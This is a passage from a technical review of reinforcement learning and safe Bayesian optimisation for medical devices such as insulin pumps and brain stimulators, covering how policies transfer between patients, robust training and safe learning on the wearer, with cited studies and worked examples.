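The most obvious differences are between people. The 30 virtual patients in Kwon and colleagues' study range from a 24 kg child to a 111 kg adult. They also differ in how strongly insulin acts on them, how fast they absorb food and injected insulin, and how quickly they clear insulin. For brain stimulators, anatomy and electrode position also matter. Surgeons can't place every electrode in exactly the same spot, and a shift of a millimetre or two changes which nerve fibres the current reaches and how clear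 a signal the device records.

One person's insulin needs also change. Many people need more around dawn. Exercise lowers glucose at once and can keep lowering it for hours, while illness usually raises the need for insulin. Insulin needs can double in late pregnancy, then drop sharply after the birth.

*Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou, 2016) measured one such effect in simulation. Its RL algorithm revised each virtual patient's insulin settings once a day. With errors in the meal information, the algorithm kept glucose in the normal range 95.66% of the time. Adding daily variation in insulin sensitivity reduced this to 93.02%, while time in hypoglycaemia stayed at 0.27%. The loss was small, but this algorithm could keep adjusting to each patient, which a frozen policy can't do.

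Testers can separate the two kinds of variation by simulating the same people twice. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) does this with 100 virtual adults. In one run, they eat three identical 105-gram meals a day and their metabolism stays constant. In the other, meal sizes and times vary, they snack at random, and their insulin sensitivity changes within and between days.

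The device changes as well. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the glucose sensor's readings can drift between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true value. At the upper end, a person at 65 mg/dL gets a reading of about 72, so the device misses the low glucose. Scar tissue grows around implanted electrodes and alters the signal, so a threshold that suited the first month may be wrong a year later.

### The premise that fails

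Researchers often represent these differences as a list of parameters $\theta$ that the device can't observe. The patient's next state then follows $P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$, so the same dose in the same observed situation can have different results in two people. *Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2016) assumes that a limited number of these parameters fully describes any patient. A model of HIV treatment in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) has 22 hidden parameters.

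Training on a patient with parameters $\theta_0$ can at best establish that

$$J_C(\pi;\theta_0) \le d$$

where $J_C$ is the expected total safety cost and $d$ the limit. The new patient's cost is $J_C(\pi;\theta_1)$. The policy, the cost function and the limit are all unchanged, but the training algorithm calculated its average using $P_{\theta_0}$, and the new patient's body follows $P_{\theta_1}$. A CMDP contains nothing that connects the two costs. The worst-case bound for constrained policy optimisation doesn't help either, because it compares two policies on one patient, and the question here concerns one policy on two patients.

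A connection exists if similar patients have similar outcomes. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, prove a bound of this kind. Suppose that two patients' probabilities of any next event differ by at most $\nu$ at each step, that their starting conditions and scores are equally close, and that each step scores between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, their expected totals then differ by at most

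$$\nu\,T\left(1+\frac{T+1}{2}\right)$$

A day of five-minute decisions has $T$ = 288. If $\nu$ is 1%, the bound on the difference is 419 unsafe readings, which is more than the 288 readings in a day. The bound therefore doesn't rule out low glucose all day for someone who differs from the training patient by one percentage point at each step. The difference is smaller in real bodies, because glucose tends to return towards its resting level and the controller reacts to new readings, but a guarantee would need a proof of this.

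### Eight algorithms on new patients

Kwon and colleagues measured how much performance is lost in practice. They combined three diabetes settings (type 1, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) with three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). For each of the nine combinations, they trained one policy with each of eight safe-RL algorithms. Each policy trained on one virtual patient for 5 million steps, or about 47 years of simulated treatment.

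They then tested the frozen policies for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in each group, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. These are the average results without the shield that they also tested:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
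| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but none of them met either one on new patients. Their time in range fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points, or two and a half hours a day. PCPO did badly on both the training patient and new patients, so its result is weak evidence about transfer.

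On new patients, low-glucose events, the more dangerous kind of error, were more frequent than high-glucose events for all seven algorithms in all three diabetes settings. The highest rate of low-glucose events was 20.8%, for TRPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes without a pump.

However, the formal constraint during training limited total cost to 100 per episode, and the results tables list clinical measures instead of that cost. The benchmark therefore shows that good clinical control didn't transfer to new patients, but not how often they exceeded the formal limit.

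### What explains the gap

Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven, but this difference doesn't explain the gap by itself, because the training patient was also scored on seven-day runs.

Training on a single patient is probably the main cause, because it gives a policy no incentive to dose cautiously for someone more sensitive to insulin. These policies also had little chance of identifying such a patient, because their inputs were 14 current quantities, such as glucose, its trend and the time since the last meal, with no long record of how the patient had responded to earlier doses. The estimate of insulin still active used the same decay curve for everyone. The gap remained even though the simulator scaled the maximum dose to each patient.

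Kwon and colleagues chose this severe test to imitate a developer with very little patient data. A company with a population of virtual patients would presumably use more than one, so the 10-point loss doesn't predict how a commercial product would perform. The benchmark includes no policy trained on many patients, so it can't show how much broader training would reduce the loss.

Part of the gap may also arise because the patient used for training in each group was easy to control. A fairer comparison for the second patient would be a policy trained on that patient. If that policy also reached only 77% in range, the shortfall would come from a difficult patient rather than a failure to generalise. Kwon and colleagues don't report such policies.

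### A dose that is safe for everyone

In a hypothetical case, a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL and the target is 110. The pump is set for someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, so it gives (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units. If this patient's glucose actually falls by 100 per unit, the dose lowers it by 140, to a dangerous 40 mg/dL.

Robust optimisation looks for the best dose that is acceptable for every patient in a stated range. If $k$ is the fall per unit and $u$ the dose, the requirement is

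$$180 - k\,u \ge 70 \quad \text{for every } k \in [25,100]$$

The most sensitive patient determines the answer, which is $u$ = 110/100 = 1.1 units.

| Fall per unit | Glucose after 1.4 units | Glucose after 1.1 units | Dose that would reach 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg/dL | 145 | 152.5 | 2.8 units |
| 50 mg/dL | 110 | 125 | 1.4 units |
| 100 mg/dL | 40 | 70 | 0.7 units |

No patient's glucose falls below 70, but the most resistant patient stays at 152.5 and the typical one at 125. The pump can give more once the first dose has acted, but the hours above target accumulate. Glucose stays higher still if the developer widens the range to include more sensitive patients. Allowing for patients whose glucose falls by 200 per unit halves the safe dose to 0.55 units, which leaves the most resistant patient at 166. Patients outside the stated range still have no protection.

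For a policy that makes many decisions, the same idea becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; J(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of patients allowed for and $J$ the total reward. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, compare this to a drone that takes a long detour every day because the direct route would be unsafe in strong wind. They consider worst-case planning often too conservative. It is also hard to compute. Even with only two fully known environments, finding the best worst-case policy without memory is NP-hard.

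### Training on varied patients

Roboticists more often use domain randomisation, in which the simulator's parameters change between training episodes. For a medical device, each episode has a different virtual patient. Training usually maximises the average score, so the result depends on the mix of patients.

Suppose that in the example 90% of training patients have a fall of 50 per unit, 5% have 25 and 5% have 100. If training minimises the average squared distance from 110, the best single dose is 1.29 units, which takes the sensitive patients down to 51. If the three kinds are equally common, the best dose is 0.93 units and the sensitive patients end at 87, so varied training protects them here only when the developer includes enough of them.

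*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that randomisation makes a policy robust only to variations within or near those used in training. If the training variations are too broad, the policy becomes cautious even on an ordinary robot, and implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong behaviour. The textbook advises measuring the system's important properties first, then randomising whatever remains uncertain.

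Medical tests of this kind sometimes use very little variation. *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (Kidane, Motayed and Wang, 2026) tested two chemotherapy policies on 100 virtual patients whose tumour growth and drug sensitivity varied by up to 10% either way. The policy that could choose any dose shrank tumours more on average, while the one limited to a few dose levels dosed patients more consistently. Insulin sensitivity varies between people by far more than 10%, so an insulin pump would need to be tested on a much wider range of patients.

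Xie and colleagues provide the fullest comparison, though it concerns a drug schedule rather than a device. In their simulation of advanced prostate cancer, a policy decides each month whether to give the drug abiraterone, based on the blood marker PSA. Pausing treatment keeps some drug-sensitive cancer cells alive, which hold back the resistant ones. The researchers trained one policy on a model fitted to clinical records, and a second, robust policy against an adversary, an algorithm that could change the tumour's growth and competition parameters during treatment to make the policy fail. The table gives the average number of months before the cancer progressed, in runs capped at 65 months.

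| Test conditions | Policy trained on the fitted model | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours behave as in the fitted model | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Parameters vary at random each month | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Adversary picks the parameters in a quarter of months | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Adversary picks them every month | 17.5 | 23.3 |
| PSA readings are wrong by up to about 20% | 33.0 | 38.7 |

The robust policy lost 1.6 months when the model was right and gained about six to eight months when the parameters shifted. Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the tumour progresses more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment. The robust policy harmed at most 1.7% of patients under any of these shifts in the tumour, compared with 9% to 29% under the other policy.

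However, the protection was quite specific to the training conditions. When the adversary chose each month from parameter sets absent from the robust policy's training, the policy's advantage shrank from 5.8 months to 1.9. With errors in the PSA readings, the robust policy lasted 10 months less. A third policy, trained with noisy readings, lasted 44.5 months with those errors. It lasted only 45.9 months with exact readings, 4.4 months less than the policy trained on the fitted model.

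Xie and colleagues also trained policies on a much broader synthetic population and tested them on 32 patients reconstructed from clinical records. The ordinary policy lasted 48.6 months, compared with 48.4 after training on a population based on those 32 patients. But when an adversary controlled a quarter of the months, it lasted only 34 months, while robust policies trained on the same broad population lasted 43 to 45. Training on many different patients had not made the ordinary policy robust to changes in a patient during treatment, which are to be expected over an implant's ten years of use.

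Making the policies robust reduced their performance only slightly in this study, but the loss may be larger for insulin. A poor decision about abiraterone takes months to matter, and the next decision can partly correct it, whereas a single insulin overdose can kill overnight. The policies could also use past readings to adapt to each patient during treatment, which probably kept the loss small.

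### Estimating the individual

A controller with memory can start with a cautious dose and adjust later doses to the patient's response. In the insulin example, the safe dose of 1.1 units lowers the most resistant patient's glucose by 27.5. The controller can calculate from this drop that $k$ is 25 and make up the shortfall with another 1.7 units, which brings glucose from 152.5 to 110.

But a wrong estimate can be dangerous. Suppose the most sensitive patient eats an unrecorded snack that raises glucose by 55 while the 1.1 units lower it by 110. The controller measures a net fall of 55 and estimates that $k$ is 50. The next time glucose is 180, it gives 1.4 units, and the patient's glucose drops to 40. A safer design would keep a range of possible values for $k$, narrow it only as evidence accumulates, and choose a dose that is safe for every value still in the range.

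At first, one patient rarely provides enough data to learn a policy from. In the HIV simulations of *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, building a model of a new patient from a single episode was infeasible. Starting from earlier patients' data and estimating only how the new patient differed gave a better policy.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, estimate how much knowledge of the individual patient could help. They used intensive-care records to build 770 simulators of sepsis patients, one per patient, and kept 70 for testing. For each test patient, they compared policies trained on the whole population, on a cluster of similar patients and on that patient's own simulator. SOFA is a score for organ failure, and lower is better. A lactate level of 4 mmol/L or more is a warning sign.

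| Policy trained on | Final SOFA score | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L | Patients with a lower final SOFA than under the population policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 7.34 | 89.2% | – |
| Similar patients | 6.61 | 91.5% | 71.4% |
| The individual | 5.63 | 97.5% | 91.4% |

These results use fixed treatment intervals. When the policies could also choose the intervals, the cluster policy still gave better SOFA scores than the population policy but kept lactate safe slightly less often, 88.4% of the time compared with 89.4%.

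No hospital could achieve the individual policy, because its simulator was fitted to the patient's whole stay, including the part still to come. The cluster policy has a milder version of this advantage, because Wang and colleagues grouped patients, including the test patients, by comparing their individual simulators. A real patient would arrive without a simulator, so a doctor would have to guess the right group from the first few measurements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a new patient's parameters from a short history remains an open problem.

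A short patient history may add little to glucose forecasts. In Kwon and colleagues' shield, tuning the forecasts to each patient's recent data reduced the average error by only 2% to 4% in type 1 diabetes, and by at most 10% in any group, compared with using average settings for that type of diabetes. Yet the tuned settings identified the right person among 90 about a third of the time, compared with about 1% by guessing, so recognising a patient's pattern evidently isn't enough to predict that patient's glucose well.

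### How many patients would a guarantee need?

Instead of guaranteeing safety for everyone, a developer can limit the chance that the next patient does badly. Schnitzer and colleagues define the violation risk of a policy as

$$r(\pi,\tilde J) = \mathbb{P}\{\theta : J(\pi,\theta) < \tilde J\}$$

The risk $r$ is the share of the population for whom performance falls below a promised level $\tilde J$. The developer trains the policy on one set of environments, tests it on a separate set, and then calculates a limit $\varepsilon$ such that $r \le \varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\eta$. The method allows for error in estimating the policy's performance in each environment. The developer may discard the worst few test cases to promise a higher level of performance, but this raises the risk limit.

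In the simplest case, where each result is known exactly and all $N$ test patients reach the promised level, the upper limit on the failure rate is $\varepsilon = 1-\eta^{1/N}$. At 95% confidence ($\eta = 0.05$), the limit is about 28% for nine patients, the number in each of Kwon and colleagues' test groups. Lowering it to 3% requires about 100 patients, and 1% requires 299, all without a failure.

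Training also needs enough patients. Xie and colleagues prove that the gap between the average performance of a policy trained on $N$ sampled patients and the best possible average in the population shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/m}$, when each patient has $m$ hidden parameters and $m$ is more than two. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many patients for their cancer model, which has four parameters, and about four million times as many for the HIV model, which has 22.

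The theorem assumes that small differences between patients have small effects on the outcome, and that training finds the best policy for the sample, which can't be guaranteed with neural networks. The condition that Xie and colleagues offer for checking the first assumption fails in their own tumour model. That model has no randomness, so two slightly different patients move from the same state to different next states, and the condition treats the patients as completely different.

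These guarantees also require the next patient to come from the same population as the sample. A simulator can supply 299 virtual patients in an afternoon, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator's population. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) extends a related guarantee for robots to populations that differ slightly from the one sampled, up to a divergence of 0.0819 in one experiment. For a normally distributed trait whose spread stays the same, that allows the average to shift by 0.4 standard deviations.

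A certificate of this kind also treats each patient's $\theta$ as fixed. A woman who becomes pregnant two years after receiving her pump is mathematically a new patient, and the sample may not have included anyone like her.

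## Can a device learn safely on the patient who wears it?

When a patient differs from everyone in the training data, the device could learn from that patient directly. But finding the best setting for someone means trying settings whose effect on that person is unknown, and some may do harm. RL researchers call this exploration, and they call staying with the settings that have worked best so far exploitation. A device that keeps learning has to do some of its exploration on the patient, whereas a frozen policy does all of it before the patient receives the device.

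### Why ordinary trial and error doesn't work

Ordinary RL needs too many trials to learn on a patient. It often takes millions, according to *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), and Kwon and colleagues' insulin policies each trained for the equivalent of 47 years. Ravivarapu and colleagues' method, SEA-DBS, learned from 4,500 decisions about whether to send a pulse to a simulated Parkinsonian brain. It saves trials by training a second network to predict the reward of each action, which gives the policy extra feedback. Beta power, the brain signal linked to symptoms, was 8% to 16% lower than with a standard algorithm.

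The time needed for 4,500 trials depends on how often the device makes a decision. SEA-DBS makes one every 2 milliseconds, so its training covers nine seconds of brain activity. An insulin pump that decides every five minutes would need more than two weeks, with a half-trained policy choosing the doses. Very short trials also provide little information. A training episode in SEA-DBS lasts 60 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the slowest beta rhythm. In a similar simulation, Gupta and colleagues found that recordings shorter than half a second were too unreliable for distinguishing good settings from poor ones.

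Trial and error also relies on seeing harm soon after the action that caused it. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) describes how clinicians programming a stimulator for mental illness wait weeks between changes and depend on patients' noisy reports of how they feel. Suppose a side effect takes a week to appear and the device changes its setting every day. By the time the patient reports the side effect, the device has used seven settings, and it is unclear which one caused it. The paper proposes measuring directly whether stimulation engages the intended brain circuit, which might cut each test to seconds or minutes. That would speed up the search for benefit, but it could still miss side effects that take a week to appear.

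Some harms are too serious for a device to cause even once while it learns. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that the safe limit differs from patient to patient.

### Starting from a setting known to be safe

The best-developed approach is safe Bayesian optimisation, and its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt (2015). SafeOpt tunes a few settings, such as current and frequency, and tries a new combination only if the results so far imply that it is safe.

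SafeOpt models the patient's response with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for every setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near settings that the device has already tried and grows with distance from them. If $\mu_t(x)$ is the predicted safety score of setting $x$ after $t$ trials and $\sigma_t(x)$ its uncertainty, the lower confidence bound is

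$$\ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$$

A larger $\beta_t$ makes the algorithm more cautious. The original version also assumes that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between settings. With $h$ as the lowest acceptable score, a new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in it satisfies

$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. In each round, the algorithm picks out the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. It tries whichever of these is most uncertain, and updates the model with the result.

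*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, an algorithm that first maps the safe region and then looks for the best setting inside it. This lets doctors ask patients only about comfort in the first stage and measure the benefit later.

Both algorithms come with a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm ever tries is safe. This is stronger than the guarantee for Kwon and colleagues' shield, which covers only one decision at a time. To get it, Sui and colleagues set

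$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(I_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$$

where $R$ is the scale of the measurement noise and $I_{t-1}$ is the most that the earlier trials could have revealed about the response. $B$ limits how irregular the response can be. (Mathematicians call the quantity it bounds a reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm.) The theorem holds only under these assumptions:

| Assumption | What the proof needs | What it means for a brain stimulator |
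|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | A correct value for $B$, and for $L$ where the algorithm uses it | A small rise in current never makes side effects jump |
| Noise | A known scale, with large errors very rare | The designer knows how far off a symptom rating can be |
| Safe start | At least one setting that is certainly safe | The patient already tolerates the clinic's setting |
| No drift | The same setting always has the same average effect | Disease, medication and scar tissue don't alter the response |

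Sui and colleagues say their method is for problems in which one decision doesn't change the situation for the next. That is roughly true of a stimulator whose effect fades within seconds. In an insulin pump, the last dose is still acting when the next one is due, so each trial would have to keep one group of settings for at least a day. Meals and exercise vary a lot from day to day, so the results would be noisy, and a single trial could include a dangerous night.

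The algorithm may also never find the best setting. If a range of painful currents separates that setting from the starting point, a search that tries only safe settings can't reach it.

### What happens when the slope is wrong

Suppose a patient's side-effect score is 2 at 2.0 mA and the limit is 5. Lower scores are better, so the device uses upper bounds instead of lower ones. The designer assumes that the score rises by at most 2 per mA. The score at current $x$ is then at most $2 + 2(x - 2.0)$, which reaches the limit at 3.5 mA, so the algorithm certifies every setting from 2.0 to 3.5 mA. But in this patient the score rises by 6 per mA.

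| Current | Highest score under the assumption | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 mA | 3 | 5 |
| 3.0 mA | 4 | 8 |
| 3.5 mA | 5 | 11 |

The patient reaches the limit at 2.5 mA, and the score at the highest certified current is more than twice the limit, even though the algorithm has followed its rules throughout.

A small first step would have exposed the mistake. At 2.25 mA the score is 3.5, above the maximum of 2.5 that the assumption allows, and the patient is still within the limit. But SafeOpt chooses the most uncertain setting, and *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) notes that early in the search this is usually on the edge of the safe set. The first test could well be at 3.5 mA. A designer can limit the size of each step, which adds a few trials.

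The device could learn the slope from the patient's own results, but Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against it. Because the algorithm chooses which results it gets, confidence bounds fitted to them may not contain the true response. They instead fix the model's smoothness before the first trial and recommend choosing it cautiously. In the example, assuming a slope of 6 per mA would certify currents only up to 2.5 mA at first. If the patient's score really rises by 2 per mA, the device would still get within 0.1 mA of the 3.5 mA limit, given exact measurements, but it would need seven trials instead of one. The extra trials seem a small burden if each takes a minute, but they would be a heavy one if each took two weeks.

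### The gap between the theorem and the software

In practice, the guarantee fails for a more basic reason. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that all earlier implementations, as far as they know, replaced the proper $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2. The theorem no longer applies after this change, and in their experiments the true response sometimes fell outside the bounds even in easy cases.

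Berkenkamp and colleagues used the value 2 themselves when they tuned the controller of a small drone. They explain that a constant value roughly limits the risk of each trial, not the risk over all trials. If the model is right, a setting exactly on the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials at the edge would have a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting. None of the drone's 30 test flights was unsafe, presumably because most used settings well inside the edge.

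Engineers can now compute a valid $\beta_t$ that is only slightly larger than the usual rule of thumb. But the formula requires $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive $B$ from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they set $B$ too low, the algorithm tried many unsafe settings. They conclude that nobody can ensure SafeOpt is safe in practice as long as its safety depends on $B$.

Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, as in the milliamp example. The Gaussian process still suggests what to try next, but its mistakes can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe. LoSBO's developers expect engineers to get the slope from physics or a detailed simulation. This is reasonable for a machine, but no law of physics gives how quickly a person's speech slurs as the current rises. The slope would have to come from earlier patients,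 and the guarantee would then fail for anyone more sensitive than they were.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the noise assumption by deriving confidence bounds for more general kinds of noise. These bounds could help when symptom ratings are more erratic at some settings than at others.

Drift is harder to handle. The standard proof requires that the safe set never shrinks, so the algorithm never withdraws a setting it has certified. Suppose the slope in the example really is 2, and 3.5 mA scores exactly 5. If the disease progresses and every score rises by 2, that setting scores 7 but stays on the safe list. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) includes time in the model and describes safe optimisation of changing systems as under-explored. Such a method must still assume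 a limit on how fast the patient can change.

### Trials in people and animals

Clinicians have good reason to want help finding stimulation settings. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, describe current programming as slow trial and error that the clinician's bias can affect. They expect it to take longer with segmented electrodes, which offer more contacts to choose from. Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024), who adapted safe Bayesian optimisation to deep brain stimulation in *SAFE-OPT*, say the process can take months.

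Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on one person with tetraplegia, stimulating the spinal cord through 32 electrodes to restore grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose which electrodes to use, while the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians believed it had mapped the whole safe region after 300 to 400 rounds, and from about round 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

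The comparison with the physicians is weaker than it looks. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition doesn't improve, but the trials were part of rehabilitation. If the patient's grip was getting stronger anyway, later patterns would have scored higher even if they were no better. A safe result in one patient is also little evidence of how often the algorithm would harm others.

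The largest human study is *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, which included nine patients with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor while the software adjusted the stimulation until it settled on the best setting. The software tried an average of 15.1 settings when a clinician had set the maximum amplitude. The average rose to 17.7, with much more variation, when the algorithm also had to find the tolerable limit. Tremor control was statistically comparable to that achieved with the patients' established settings.

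Tremor is close to an ideal target because it responds quickly and a watch can measure it, so the result may not carry over to walking, mood or speech. Fifteen people are also too few to establish safety. Even if none of them had a serious side effect, the true rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes six rats stimulated during a mental task. After every response, the software added the reaction time to its model and chose the next amplitude. In all six rats, it settled on an amplitude that shortened reaction times and was similar to the one found by testing the whole range. The software optimised only for faster reactions, so the experiment shows that quick learning in a living brain is possible, but not that it is safe.

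*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* reports simulations in which standard Bayesian optimisation did poorly when stimulation had a small effect, as it does in most neurological and psychiatric uses. The algorithm kept testing settings at the edges of the permitted range, where its predictions were least certain and side effects are most likely. Correcting for this improved the results substantially.

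### Fast learners tested only in simulation

The newest RL methods for brain stimulators need few trials, but they generally lack SafeOpt's check on which settings they may try. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm is a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of RL that compares a fixed list of options without modelling how one choice affects the next. Six of the 31 combinations in its warm-up use the maximum amplitude, which is twice that of the constant stimulation chosen for comparison. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that found this range safe in living subjects, but a range that is safe in general can still contain settings that a particular patient can't tolerate.

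After the warm-up, the best-performing version discards only six settings and keeps 25. The algorithm restarts and repeats the warm-up whenever a timer runs out or the brain signal changes by more than a threshold. The reported results for symptoms and power exclude the warm-up, the exploratory phase that is riskiest for a patient.

The reward includes beta power, energy use and pauses in stimulation, but not side effects. Patients can veto a setting that feels wrong. In a simulated test, the algorithm settled on the second-best setting within 36 one-second rounds of a veto. A neural network would be harder to correct. But patients can veto a setting only after it has caused discomfort, and they can't do so while asleep.

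*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* trains its policy on a computer model with ten neurons in each brain region. The paper calls this model a brain-on-chip, but it reports no learning in living or lab-grown tissue. The policy trained for at most 5,000 steps of a tenth of a second, or just over eight minutes, and could choose any amplitude up to the same maximum. The paper's contribution is a policy that relies on signals an implant could record in a patient, whereas many earlier policies used one that only a simulator can supply. The proposed fine-tuning inside the patient remains untested, since the experiments trained and evaluated the policy on the same simulated brain.

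### Pacemakers and defibrillators

The discussion is at an earlier stage for heart devices. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues (2025) reviewed safe exploration for programming pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. They argue that exploration could find settings that suit the individual better, but could harm patients if it is unconstrained. The safe-RL methods they survey come from other automated systems, so the case for using them in heart devices rests mainly on analogy.

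Judging from general physiology, safe learning is probably easier for some device settings than for others. The delay between a pacemaker's pulses to the upper and lower chambers of the heart affects every heartbeat, so a device with a suitable sensor could compare a few similar delays within minutes and return to the previous one if blood flow fell.

Rules like the one a defibrillator uses to recognise a lethal rhythm are much safer to learn from recordings of past patients than from the patient wearing the device. If a patient has one such rhythm every two years, observing ten under each of two settings would take 40 years, and the first one that a setting misses could kill the patient.

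### Four compromises

Designers can reduce the risk of learning on the patient in several ways, and a device could combine them.

| Compromise | How it reduces risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a few bounded settings of a fixed controller | The device can't leave the approved range | A range that suits most patients may be too wide for some |
| Start from a population model | The patient goes through fewer trials | The model may be wrong for this patient |
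| Update slowly and roll back if results worsen | Each change is small and reversible | Harm can occur before the device detects it |
| Have a clinician approve each change | A person can refuse a bad setting | The patient gets few trials |

Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018), in *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model*, use a fast inner loop to deliver stimulation according to a set formula and a slow outer loop to adjust the formula's parameters. Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, restrict the policy further. At each decision it can only raise, lower or keep the frequency, pulse width and amplitude, within hard limits. In a model of a rat's brain circuit, it reduced the abnormal rhythm by 45% with 80% less electrical charge than continuous stimulation. The policy cannot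 jump straight to the maximum, but it can still get there through repeated small steps.

Adjusting only a few settings also makes safe optimisation feasible. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that SafeOpt needs a finite list of combinations of settings to check. If each setting has ten levels, three settings give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. A neural network has thousands of adjustable weights, far too many for this method.

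In *Coprocessor Actor Critic*, Pan, Schrum and colleagues (2024) show how much a population model can reduce the learning a device must do on the patient. Their system stimulates the brain after a stroke to help the patient reach for objects. It first learns in a simulator which arm movements are useful, since that is much the same for everyone. On the patient, it only has to learn which movement each stimulation produces. They allowed 25 episodes, because more would exhaust a real stroke patient, and on many tasks the system needed less than a tenth of the usual number of trials.

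These tests were also simulations, and they used the same simulator as the first stage, so the population model had no errors. Pan, Schrum and colleagues state that they haven't guaranteed safety during learning and that any use in patients would need such a guarantee.

Slow updating, like the daily revisions in Daskalaki and colleagues' simulations, suits insulin better. But rollback only works if the device can detect that an update has done harm. Suppose a patient has a low once every ten days on average, and an update doubles the rate. The device returns to the old settings if it counts 11 or more lows in 60 days. If lows occur independently, this rule would wrongly reverse a harmless update about 4% of the time, and would reverse the harmful one only 65% of the time. By the end of the 60 days, the harmful update would have given the patient about 12 lows instead of six. A shorter test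 would be even less reliable. The stricter test of Thomas and colleagues, which a change must pass before it takes effect, needed three to six months of data.

The old settings may also have become dangerous. If a woman's insulin pump responded to a problem in the week after she gave birth by returning to last month's settings, it could give her twice the insulin she needs. A cautious fallback that clinicians review regularly would be safer than the last settings that worked.

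Having a clinician approve every change protects the patient most, but it is also the slowest arrangement. The search in the tremor study needed about 15 settings. At one change per visit and four visits a year, that would take nearly four years. Even with a clinician always available, it would take about seven months if each setting needed two weeks to show its effect.

A clinician can instead approve a range and let the device search within it, as in part of the tremor study, where clinicians set the maximum amplitude. This works best when the effects show quickly and someone is present to stop the search. The device also needs a rule for situations where no setting is known to be safe, such as when the patient starts a new drug. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm should then stop and request an expert's input. While waiting, a brain stimulator could usually return to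 the clinic's setting, but an insulin pump running overnight would need a simple backup controller to take over.

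## What can past patients' records show before anyone is treated?

Treatment records show what happened after decisions that doctors, patients or other controllers have already made, so they are an alternative to trying out settings on the wearer. Offline RL learns a policy from these records alone. Off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how well a new policy would perform, even though the recorded treatments followed a different one.

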